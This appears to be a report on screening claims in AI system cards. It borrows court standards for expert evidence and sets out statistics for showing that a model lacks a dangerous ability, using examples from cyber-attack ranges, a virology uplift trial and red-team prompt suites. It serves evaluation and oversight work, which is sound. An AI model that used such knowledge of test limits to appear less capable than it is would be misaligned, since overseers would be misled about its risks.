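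In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier studies of patients. The trial judge excluded this testimony because scientists did not generally accept such methods as proof of cause. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's methods were more likely than not to be reliable, and the Court suggested five factors for them to consider:

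- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- how widely scientists in the field accept it

No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others. The Bendectin plaintiffs lost again when their case returned to the appeals court. Their experts had done the research for the lawsuit, nobody had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods. The court wrote that it had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". Readers of a system card sometimes have little more than the developer's qualifications, conclusions and assurances.

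In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer, and four studies of people. Two of those four found no significant connection, one did not mention PCBs, and one involved people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court saw an "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion. A judge can therefore exclude an expert whose method is respectable but whose conclusion doesn't follow. Justice Stevens objected that the majority had dismissed the studies one at a time, when the experts had relied on all of them together and on the patient's medical records.

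*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's task of screening testimony to experts who are not scientists. An engineer wanted to testify that a tyre had burst because of a defect. He used his own four-factor test to rule out other causes, such as too little air. Some of the factors pointed to too little air, but he blamed a defect anyway. The Court ruled that an expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as experts do in their ordinary work. It noted that nobody had argued the engineer would have reached the same conclusion in a report to Michelin, his former employer.

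### What Rule 702 requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main points of these decisions. Williams (2026), in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, reproduces the current text. The witness must be qualified, and the side that offers the testimony must show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, in a trial without one) to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
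- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

Expert testimony in an asbestos case failed part (b). Two experts said that a man had developed cancer from fibres on his father's work clothes, but neither knew how much asbestos the father had encountered at work. The court considered their conclusion unsupported without that information, however much they knew about cancer. A report that a model failed a test has a similar gap if it omits how many attempts the model got or which tools it could use.

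The latest amendment, from 2023, stresses that the side offering the testimony must satisfy each requirement. It also changes part (d) to discourage experts from claiming more than their methods can support. Garrett's *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence* quotes the accompanying committee note, which advises forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty. The same advice would suit developers who write that a model "cannot" do something.

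A judge who admits expert testimony has decided that its methods are reliable, not that its conclusions are correct. Two experts who disagree can both pass if both used reliable methods, and the jury then chooses between them. *Daubert* caused some confusion because the Court described cross-examination as the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Some judges took this to mean they should admit unreliable testimony and leave its problems to the jury. According to the National Academies, the 2023 committee found that many courts had made this mistake when they considered whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly.

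Readers of a long system card can easily make a similar mistake. A test that could not have detected the ability in question should count for nothing, but a reader may give it a little weight, and ten such tests can then look like a strong case. Screening can also mislead, because people may mistake admission for approval. For this reason, some appeals courts advise judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury. A developer could likewise be tempted to advertise that its evidence had passed a screen.

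### A valid method and a valid use of it

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reviewed forensic methods such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that its results are repeatable and accurate and have measured its error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it properly, did so in the case at hand, and doesn't overstate the result. The two kinds correspond roughly to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

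PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison had foundational validity, though with more false matches than many jurors would expect. An examiner can still misuse the method, for example by looking at the suspect's print first and then finding matching features in a blurred print from the crime scene. PCAST found that bite-mark comparison did not have foundational validity, and an examiner cannot make up for that by being careful.

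For an AI test, foundational validity would mean that the test reliably detects the ability it targets in models that have it. Validity as applied would mean that the evaluators tested the right version of the model, gave it working tools and enough time, and reported the result accurately. A peer-reviewed paper about a benchmark may establish foundational validity, but it cannot show that a developer later ran the benchmark properly.

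### Turning the factors into questions

Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, apply the *Daubert* factors to AI tools that produce evidence for trials and find problems under most of the factors. Courts often don't know what data a company used to test its tool, trade secrets limit peer review, and error rates can change as the tool or its surroundings change. AI also develops faster than professional bodies can agree on standards. Claims about a new model raise all of these problems, but they support a decision about release instead of a verdict. This report adapts the questions below from the court's factors by analogy, and they have no official standing.

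| Test in court | Question for an AI evaluation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | What result would show that the claim is false, and could this test have produced it? | The developer explains away every success |
| Error rate | How often does the test miss an ability that a model has, or detect one that it lacks? | Nobody has tried the test on a system known to have the ability |
| Standards and controls | Did the developer fix the tasks, budget, scoring and threshold before it saw any results? | The definition of success changed during testing |
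| Peer review | Have outsiders examined the method and the records? | Outsiders get only a prose summary |
| General acceptance | Do other evaluators use this kind of test for this kind of claim? | Only the developer uses it, and cannot explain why |
| Sufficient data | Were there enough tasks and attempts, and enough elicitation? | The developer stopped after one short run |
| Reliable application | Did the test run properly, on the system that the developer plans to release? | Crashed tools count as failures by the model |
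| Fit | Does the test measure what the claim is about? | A quiz score supports a claim about practical work |

When the claim is that a model lacks an ability, the most important error is failing to detect an ability it has. The most direct check is to give the same test to people or models known to have the ability. If they fail too, the new model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If they succeed, the test can detect at least some forms of the ability.

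Fixing the protocol in advance protects against the kind of error a fingerprint examiner can make. Someone who has read a model's transcripts can always find a reason not to count a partial success. If the reason is a good one, the developer should report the result under both the old and new definitions of success, so that others can see how much the change affects the result.

Of the factors courts use, general acceptance deserves the least weight. AI developers routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores while many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, and a test that few people use may be the best one available for a new ability.

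The appeals court in *Daubert* trusted research more if the experts had done it independently of the lawsuit. It was referring to research into whether a drug causes harm in general. Nobody can investigate why a particular person fell ill until that person is ill and may already be thinking of suing. Tests of a new AI model have a similar limit. Nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers nearly always run them in order to release it. But a developer can use a method that others established beforehand, so that only the particular run is new.

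Drawing on *Kumho*, a screener could also ask whether the developer would trust the same test if it had a commercial reason to find the ability.

### Does the test fit the claim?

The question of fit needs more than a line in a table, because a claim and a test can sound alike and still be about different things. To judge whether the two match, the brief from Stanford HAI considers five types of validity:

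- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: does the evaluation take into account what happens when people act on the scores?

The brief applies these to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. It considers three claims that a developer might make after a model scores highly. The claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences is mostly supported. The claim that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general would need more evidence, such as results from other fields like medicine and engineering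 and from open-ended questions. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, because GPQA contains no logic puzzles or philosophy and nobody has shown that its scores predict performance on them.

Stanford HAI calls its ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the same evidence differently. But the method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to declare GPQA good or bad, since the same score can pass for one claim and fail for another. The brief also recommends something close to a screen, in which a developer would have to state which claims its evaluations support, and why those evaluations are valid evidence, before its system is used in an area such as healthcare.

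In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) add a rule for what should happen when the evidence falls short. They are mainly concerned with claims about people. In one example, an employer uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, and rejects those with short predicted stays because it takes this as a sign that they lack diligence. The predictions may be accurate, but they don't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over poor conditions or better offers.

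Under their proposal, an institution would write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on. The document would state the claim, the evidence and the limits of its use. If the evidence proved inadequate, the institution would have to restrict the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider decisions it had already made. Their example of a well-supported claim is that software can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors define the disease clearly and can see its signs in the photographs, so there is a sound reference to compare the software with. Whether the software should guide treatment in a particular clinic is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

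Part of their argument is mathematical. Let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for a hidden property. Then:

p_q(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

Here p(*o*) describes how often each observation occurs, and q(*z* | *o*) is a theory of how the hidden property relates to the observations. Every choice of q is compatible with the same p(*o*), so we cannot tell from the observations alone which theory is right, and collecting more of the same kind doesn't help. Choosing between the theories requires either a different kind of evidence or a defensible assumption.

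This matters for claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose *o* is a record of failed attempts and *z* is whether the model has the ability. The failures could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the prompts or tools were too poor to bring it out. A thousand more failures with the same prompts and tools would fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, the evaluators have to change something that would help a capable model, such as the tools, the budget or the amount of extra training.

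Many arguments for a release also join several claims together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why each claim can be sound when the overall argument is not. He writes the problem as:

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

Good evidence for each of two successive steps does not guarantee that the two steps together are justified. The main example comes from legal work. A model does well on a legal benchmark, and people conclude that it can reason about law. A company then builds a research tool on the model, and a law firm approves the tool for client work, expecting its lawyers to catch the tool's mistakes. The benchmark measured only the model's answers to set questions, not the tool's output, the lawyers' corrected work or the effects on clients.

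If the firm runs a good study of its own lawyers using the tool on a sample of its cases, that study may justify using the tool, but it would be just as convincing without the benchmark. If the firm has only the benchmark and a study of how well lawyers correct some other tool, it has two sound results but nothing connecting them. Reynolds recommends comparing each pair of neighbouring steps in the argument on five points: the system or object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where the steps differ, someone needs separate evidence to connect them. As a real case where this went wrong, he cites vendors that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up or false statements) because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in answers to more than 17% of queries.

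His approach also helps with the disagreement in *Joiner*. Justice Stevens was right that several weak studies can add up to a good case, but only if they are about the same thing. Five imperfect tests of whether one model can break into networks may support one another, while a test of an older model, a quiz about network security and a survey of users may not. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is between different systems, so it needs a bridge too.

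### An absence claim goes through the screen

A hypothetical developer wants to sell access to a new model without restrictions on cybersecurity work. It says the model "cannot take over a small company's computer network without expert help". Its evidence is a test on ten simulated networks, with 20 attempts on each. All 200 attempts failed.

The claim is relevant because the developer uses it to justify selling the model without restrictions. But no finite number of tests can show that a model "cannot" do something. The screener asks the developer to restate the claim, and the developer changes it to "the model would very rarely succeed, even with the best tools that a customer could reasonably build". A single success no longer automatically refutes the claim, but frequent successes would. The decision then depends on how the developer ran the test, and three different sets of records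 would lead to three outcomes.

This evidence is **admitted**. The developer wrote down the tasks, budget and definition of a takeover before the first attempt, and gave a copy to an outside evaluator. Professional security testers broke into all ten networks, and an older AI system with specialised attack software broke into six, so the test can detect this ability in both people and AI systems. The developer tested a version of the model that didn't refuse, and used several harnesses. It also raised the budget tenfold on some networks and saw no improvement. The evaluator repeated 40 of the attempts and got the same results. The networks resemble those of real small companies, including their monitoring software.

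The claim can now go to whoever decides on the release. They may still reject it, for example if another team found that the model could get halfway into several of the networks. The next section covers the statistical question of how much 200 failures can prove, even under these conditions.

**The evidence is admitted for a narrower claim.** The protocol was equally careful, but the developer used only its own simple harness and stopped every attempt after two hours. The evidence supports the claim that the model rarely succeeds with that harness in that time. That claim doesn't justify the planned release, because customers could use a better harness and let the model run for days. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect performance. The developer can run the missing tests or offer the model only in a product that enforces the test conditions.

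This evidence is refused because a model that was very good at breaking into networks could have produced the same 200 failures. According to the records, the login service on the simulated networks was down during 120 of the attempts. In most of the others, the model declined to take part because of its safety training. Nobody had checked whether a person or another model could complete the tasks, and the developer chose its definition of a takeover after reading the transcripts.

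A refusal to admit the evidence means only that the developer has no usable evidence for this claim, not that the model is dangerous. The developer could repair the test, or drop the claim and argue that its safeguards make the release acceptable, which would be a different claim whose evidence would also need screening.

Most real cases would be less clear than these examples. If the login service had been down during 20 attempts instead of 120, a screener could reasonably discard those 20 and admit the rest. Two screeners might disagree about whether a two-hour limit narrows the claim or makes the whole test useless.

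### Do judges apply the rule consistently?

Judges can choose which factors to use, and since *Joiner* an appeals court may overturn a decision to admit or exclude an expert only if the judge applied the wrong legal standard or abused their discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about similar testimony, and both could be upheld on appeal.

The National Academies describe several disagreements between courts. In one case, a trial judge found an environmental expert unqualified because he had worked on industrial waste and the dispute was about sewage from apartments. The appeals court thought his experience was sufficient. In another, an appeals court criticised a judge for faulting the experts too heavily for not publishing their opinions, since studies of rare diseases are uncommon. The 2023 committee's complaint about courts that left questions of reliability to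 the jury is stronger evidence, because it concerns a pattern across many decisions. None of this shows how often courts disagree. Measuring that would require giving the same testimony to several judges, as NeurIPS did when it gave the same papers to separate committees.

Some judges also find the science difficult. In a 2001 study by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only 5% of the 400 state trial judges surveyed showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong), and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Baker (2025) argues in *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role* that partisan experts and increasingly complex science have put judges under strain, and that experts should rely more on data-driven statistical methods.

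This is a good reason to borrow the courts' questions without assuming they will produce the same answer every time. A body that screens AI claims could at least publish its reasons, so that developers have examples of what has passed.

### The trouble with Rule 707

American courts have themselves been trying to extend Rule 702 to AI. Currently, a party can sometimes avoid the rule by submitting a machine's output without an expert to explain it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. If Rule 702 would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion, the machine's output would be admitted only if it satisfied parts (a) to (d) of that rule, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* includes an example from the drafters of Rule 707, an AI diagnostic report that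 concludes a doctor missed a disease.

The proposal has not become a rule. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, over the Justice Department's opposition. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a 13-page letter in which the department argued that existing rules covered the problem. Other critics expected the rule to raise costs for people who could not afford technical experts, or feared that it would apply to ordinary evidence such as location data.

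On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee put off a decision while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and planned a symposium (Overley, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, 2026). In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision. Experts who spoke to the advisory committee on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

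Rule 707 would not apply to a company's decision to release a model, but the debate about it has exposed two problems that an AI screen would share. The first is vocabulary. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), critics objected that each reader would have to translate a rule written for human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms, and urged the committee to define standards for machines itself. The second is secrecy, because a hearing about a tool's reliability would probably require its vendor to reveal error rates, training data and validation studies, which many vendors don't want to do. Williams would add requirements for transparency and detailed record-keeping to the rule. An AI screen would need similar requirements from the start, since the outcomes in the network example depended almost entirely on records.

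### Should there be a pass mark?

Wexler (2026), in *Metrics Not Thresholds*, draws a different lesson from evidence law. She argues that regulators of AI tools for criminal investigations and trials should require or encourage measures of reliability that the people who rely on the tools can understand, rather than require a tool to reach a fixed level of performance before anyone uses it.

*Daubert* offers some support for this, because it has judges consider a method's error rate but sets no maximum. A fixed pass mark can also be too crude, because an error rate that is tolerable when detectives are looking for leads may be too high to justify a conviction. A hospital would have learned little about its own wards from a minimum AUC for the Epic Sepsis Model, but knowing the share of flagged patients who had sepsis would have helped it plan for false alarms.

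The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) took the opposite position before Wexler's article appeared. It supported a federal requirement that agencies not use an AI system unless they could show, with test results, that it would bring the expected benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks. The center wanted the police to follow the same approach wherever AI affected people's rights.

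The best reply to Wexler, for the release of a general-purpose model, is that a metric helps only people who can act on it. A judge can exclude a doubtful result, and a hospital can reject a sepsis tool. But if someone uses a public model to attack a company's network, that company had no chance to check the model's error rate and refuse. Someone has to decide for everyone who might be harmed, and needs to know beforehand what result would stop the release.

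Wexler's argument is therefore strongest for claims that a system is fit for a particular job, where a competent buyer makes the decision. For claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, developers should publish clear metrics and also commit to a threshold. Her objection doesn't count against the screen itself in either case, since throwing out a test because the login service was down sets a minimum standard only for the evidence, not for the model.

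### Who would be the judge?

In a trial, the two sides have opposite interests and a neutral judge decides between them. The opposing side has a reason to look for faults in an expert's work and can question the expert directly. Judges depend on these challenges, since Rule 702 doesn't require them to make findings about an expert unless a party objects. When a company considers releasing a model, it usually offers the evidence, judges it and makes the decision, and there may be nobody with access to the records who has a reason to object.

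A buyer can fill part of this gap when the claim is about fitness for use. A hospital considering a sepsis model has its own patients to think about and can refuse to switch the system on. Small hospitals may lack the staff to screen the evidence, but several could share the work, or they could rely on a larger hospital's screening and check that its patients and procedures are similar enough to their own.

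Absence and safeguard claims about general-purpose models are harder, because much of the risk falls on people who aren't customers. Here it makes sense to separate the roles of opposing side and judge, as a court does. A third-party evaluator could act as the opposing side, with access to the test records and instructions to look for the strongest objections. Someone else would rule on those objections, since an evaluator shouldn't decide whether its own criticism is right. This could be a public body or a panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for NeurIPS. A company's own safety board would be a weaker choice, but it could be useful if it published its reasons and didn't answer to the people in charge of the launch.

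Whoever takes the judge's role would also need technical help. In his partial dissent in *Daubert*, Chief Justice Rehnquist worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". An AI screen could be staffed by people who already understand the tests, but many of them work for the developers or hope to. The screeners would also need enough time. A court can postpone a trial when an expert's data arrive late, whereas a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to go ahead. The simplest safeguard is to agree in advance that the developer cannot use a claim to justify the release until someone has screened the evidence for it.

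## How much testing a claim needs before it can be relied on

The hypothetical developer in the last section had a record of 200 failed attempts to take over small companies' networks. A model that succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts would still fail 200 times in a row about 82% of the time. But the failures are evidence against higher success rates, and a reviewer can calculate which rates they rule out.

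The usual method is a one-sided test. The reviewer picks a threshold, such as a success rate of 1%, and assumes that the model is at or above it. The burden of proof is on the developer, who must produce results that would be very unlikely if that assumption were true. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) puts absence claims in this form.

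### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another. The chance that it fails once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it fails all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a reviewer rejects any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

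(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate after zero successes.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A developer that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs 299 clean trials, since 298 leave the upper bound slightly above 1%. Doctors estimate this bound with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned that a treatment without observed complications may still be risky.

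The 95% figure means that a model whose rate is at or above the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. How likely the model is to be dangerous after it passes also depends on how likely that was before the test.

### A good model can fail the test

A test that almost never passes a dangerous model will also fail many acceptable ones. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). The chance is 74% at a true rate of 0.1% and 97% at 0.01%. The probability of passing an acceptable model is called the test's power.

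The developer can give a model below the threshold a better chance of passing by running more trials, provided the rules allow a few successes. With 473 trials and at most one success allowed, a model with a 1% success rate still passes less than 5% of the time, while a model at 0.1% now passes 92% of the time. Models closer to the threshold need many more trials. For a model at 0.5% to have about an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need roughly 1,940 trials, with up to 12 successes allowed.

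Many evaluations are far smaller than this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small to support the accompanying policy claims, given the thresholds those claims implied. The models may still have lacked the abilities.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites, most of them collections of prompts that try to get harmful answers. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. The largest had 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would give no harmful answers 59% of the time on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts. Kaur concludes that such suites are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic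 ones.

### Stopping early without cheating

Suppose a developer runs 299 trials, sees one success, dismisses it as bad luck and reruns the test. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each round by recording no successes, so it has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. A reviewer who sees only the last round would think the test had a 5% error rate.

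In a sequential test, the evaluator may check the results after every trial because the test's rules account for repeated checks. After each trial, the evaluator updates a ratio that compares how well two success rates explain the results so far, for instance a harmless 0.1% and a dangerous 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it divides the ratio by 10. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator accepts the absence claim.

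*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the mathematical reason for the threshold of 20. If the model is dangerous, a ratio of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks it or when the testing stops. In a run with no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials. One success raises the total to 587 trials, but the developer can continue the same run instead of starting again.

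Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator also stops if the ratio falls too low. They report that when the model lacks the ability, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, found in simulations that methods which allow constant monitoring detect a real effect less often than a test planned for a given sample size. Here, allowing constant monitoring raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 332.

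### Ten abilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities. Suppose a model has ten of them, each appearing at a rate of exactly 1%, and the developer runs 299 trials for each. Each ability has about a 5% chance of never appearing in its trials, so the chance that the developer misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of tests. Each ability then gets 0.5%, and the number of clean trials per ability rises to

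*n* = ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 528

The total rises from 2,990 trials to 5,280. The stricter tests also have less power. A model with a rate of only 0.01% for each ability would pass all ten of them 59% of the time, compared with 74% for the original ten. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which is more lenient because it ranks the results and holds only the strongest to the 0.5% limit, the next to 1%, and so on up to 5%.

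The correction matters when the developer can use each claim separately, for example by switching off the safeguards for whichever abilities pass. It is unnecessary if the developer may deploy the model only when all ten abilities pass, because a model with even one ability at 1% would still have to pass that ability's test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide a real danger. Experiments on whether AI helps people do something dangerous usually start by assuming that it makes no difference and look for evidence that it does, and a stricter correction raises the amount of evidence required. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the Bonferroni correction kept false findings rare but detected only about 1.3 of 3 real effects on average. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that such experiments use lenient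 corrections and report both raw and corrected results. It also recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

Tests that take hours and use a lot of computing rarely get close to 299 trials. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10.

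Three successes are more than enough to refute a claim that the model can't do this, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second. If the two were equally good and had nine completions between them, the second would still lead by three or more about 18% of the time. These counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

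A second simulation gives stronger evidence for this. The first checkpoint failed to complete "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial control systems, but the second completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's April post doesn't give the number of failed attempts, but ten failures would have ruled out only success rates above 26%. UK AISI noted at the time that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the simulation, so the result didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Anyone who had taken the failure as proof that the model lacked this ability would have been wrong about the next checkpoint within weeks.

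Neither simulation had active defenders, so the successes don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

### The novice trial

By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this helped beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 76 of them could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that mimic parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

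Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be too hard. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

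Other results pointed towards some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a clear result on the main measure would have.

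The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, in which they set the largest acceptable effect in advance and check that the interval stays within that limit. This trial would have passed with a limit of a fivefold increase in success but failed with a limit of a twofold increase.

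A fivefold limit would have some basis in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, where forecasters associated a future finding of a fivefold increase with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Whether a doubling is the right threshold is a policy decision, and the forecast is uncertain.

Even the evidence against a fivefold effect applies only to these users and the models of mid-2025. Participants got four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

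### When 200 trials are worth ten

The sample sizes above assume that trials are independent, but trials on the same task rarely are. If a model fails to break into a network because it lacks a particular technique, it will probably fail the next attempt for the same reason. The hypothetical developer made 20 attempts on each of ten networks, so the 200 failures could be equivalent to anywhere from ten to 200 independent trials.

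A standard approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how alike the results on one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, the developer's 200 trials are worth about 69, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to roughly 4%. With *ρ* = 0.5 they are worth about 19, and the bound is nearly 15%. Kaur considers this a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the dependence directly. When every attempt fails, however, the data give no indication of how alike the results on one task would be, so the developer has to estimate *ρ* from other models or assume a cautious value. More networks would help more than further attempts on the same ten.

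Published results often don't make clear what the developer counted. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes elicit a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more for users.

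*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems in newer reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, and the model could try each one 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even less useful, because it may be a low success rate rounded down.

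### Weak elicitation affects every trial

More trials reduce random error, but not an error that all the trials share. Suppose a simple harness produces only a fifth of the successes that a skilled user would get. If 299 trials with that harness produce no successes, putting its success rate below 1%, the skilled user's rate could still be almost 5%.

On one of UK AISI's longest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 failed at least once with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but succeeded on every attempt without the limit. UK AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limited results understate what the models can do.

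Kaur shows how much the quality of the search can matter. Suppose an expert team's search would find a dangerous ability 90% of the time in a model that has it, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time in a model that doesn't. A single search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by nine (0.9/0.1). Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, somebody has to measure the team's success rate by trying the search on a model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Each search also counts as only one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

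*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found everything a model can do. This is right if an upper bound must hold for every tool and training method that anyone may ever invent. But a developer that controls access to its model can make a narrower claim about what users will be able to do with the product.

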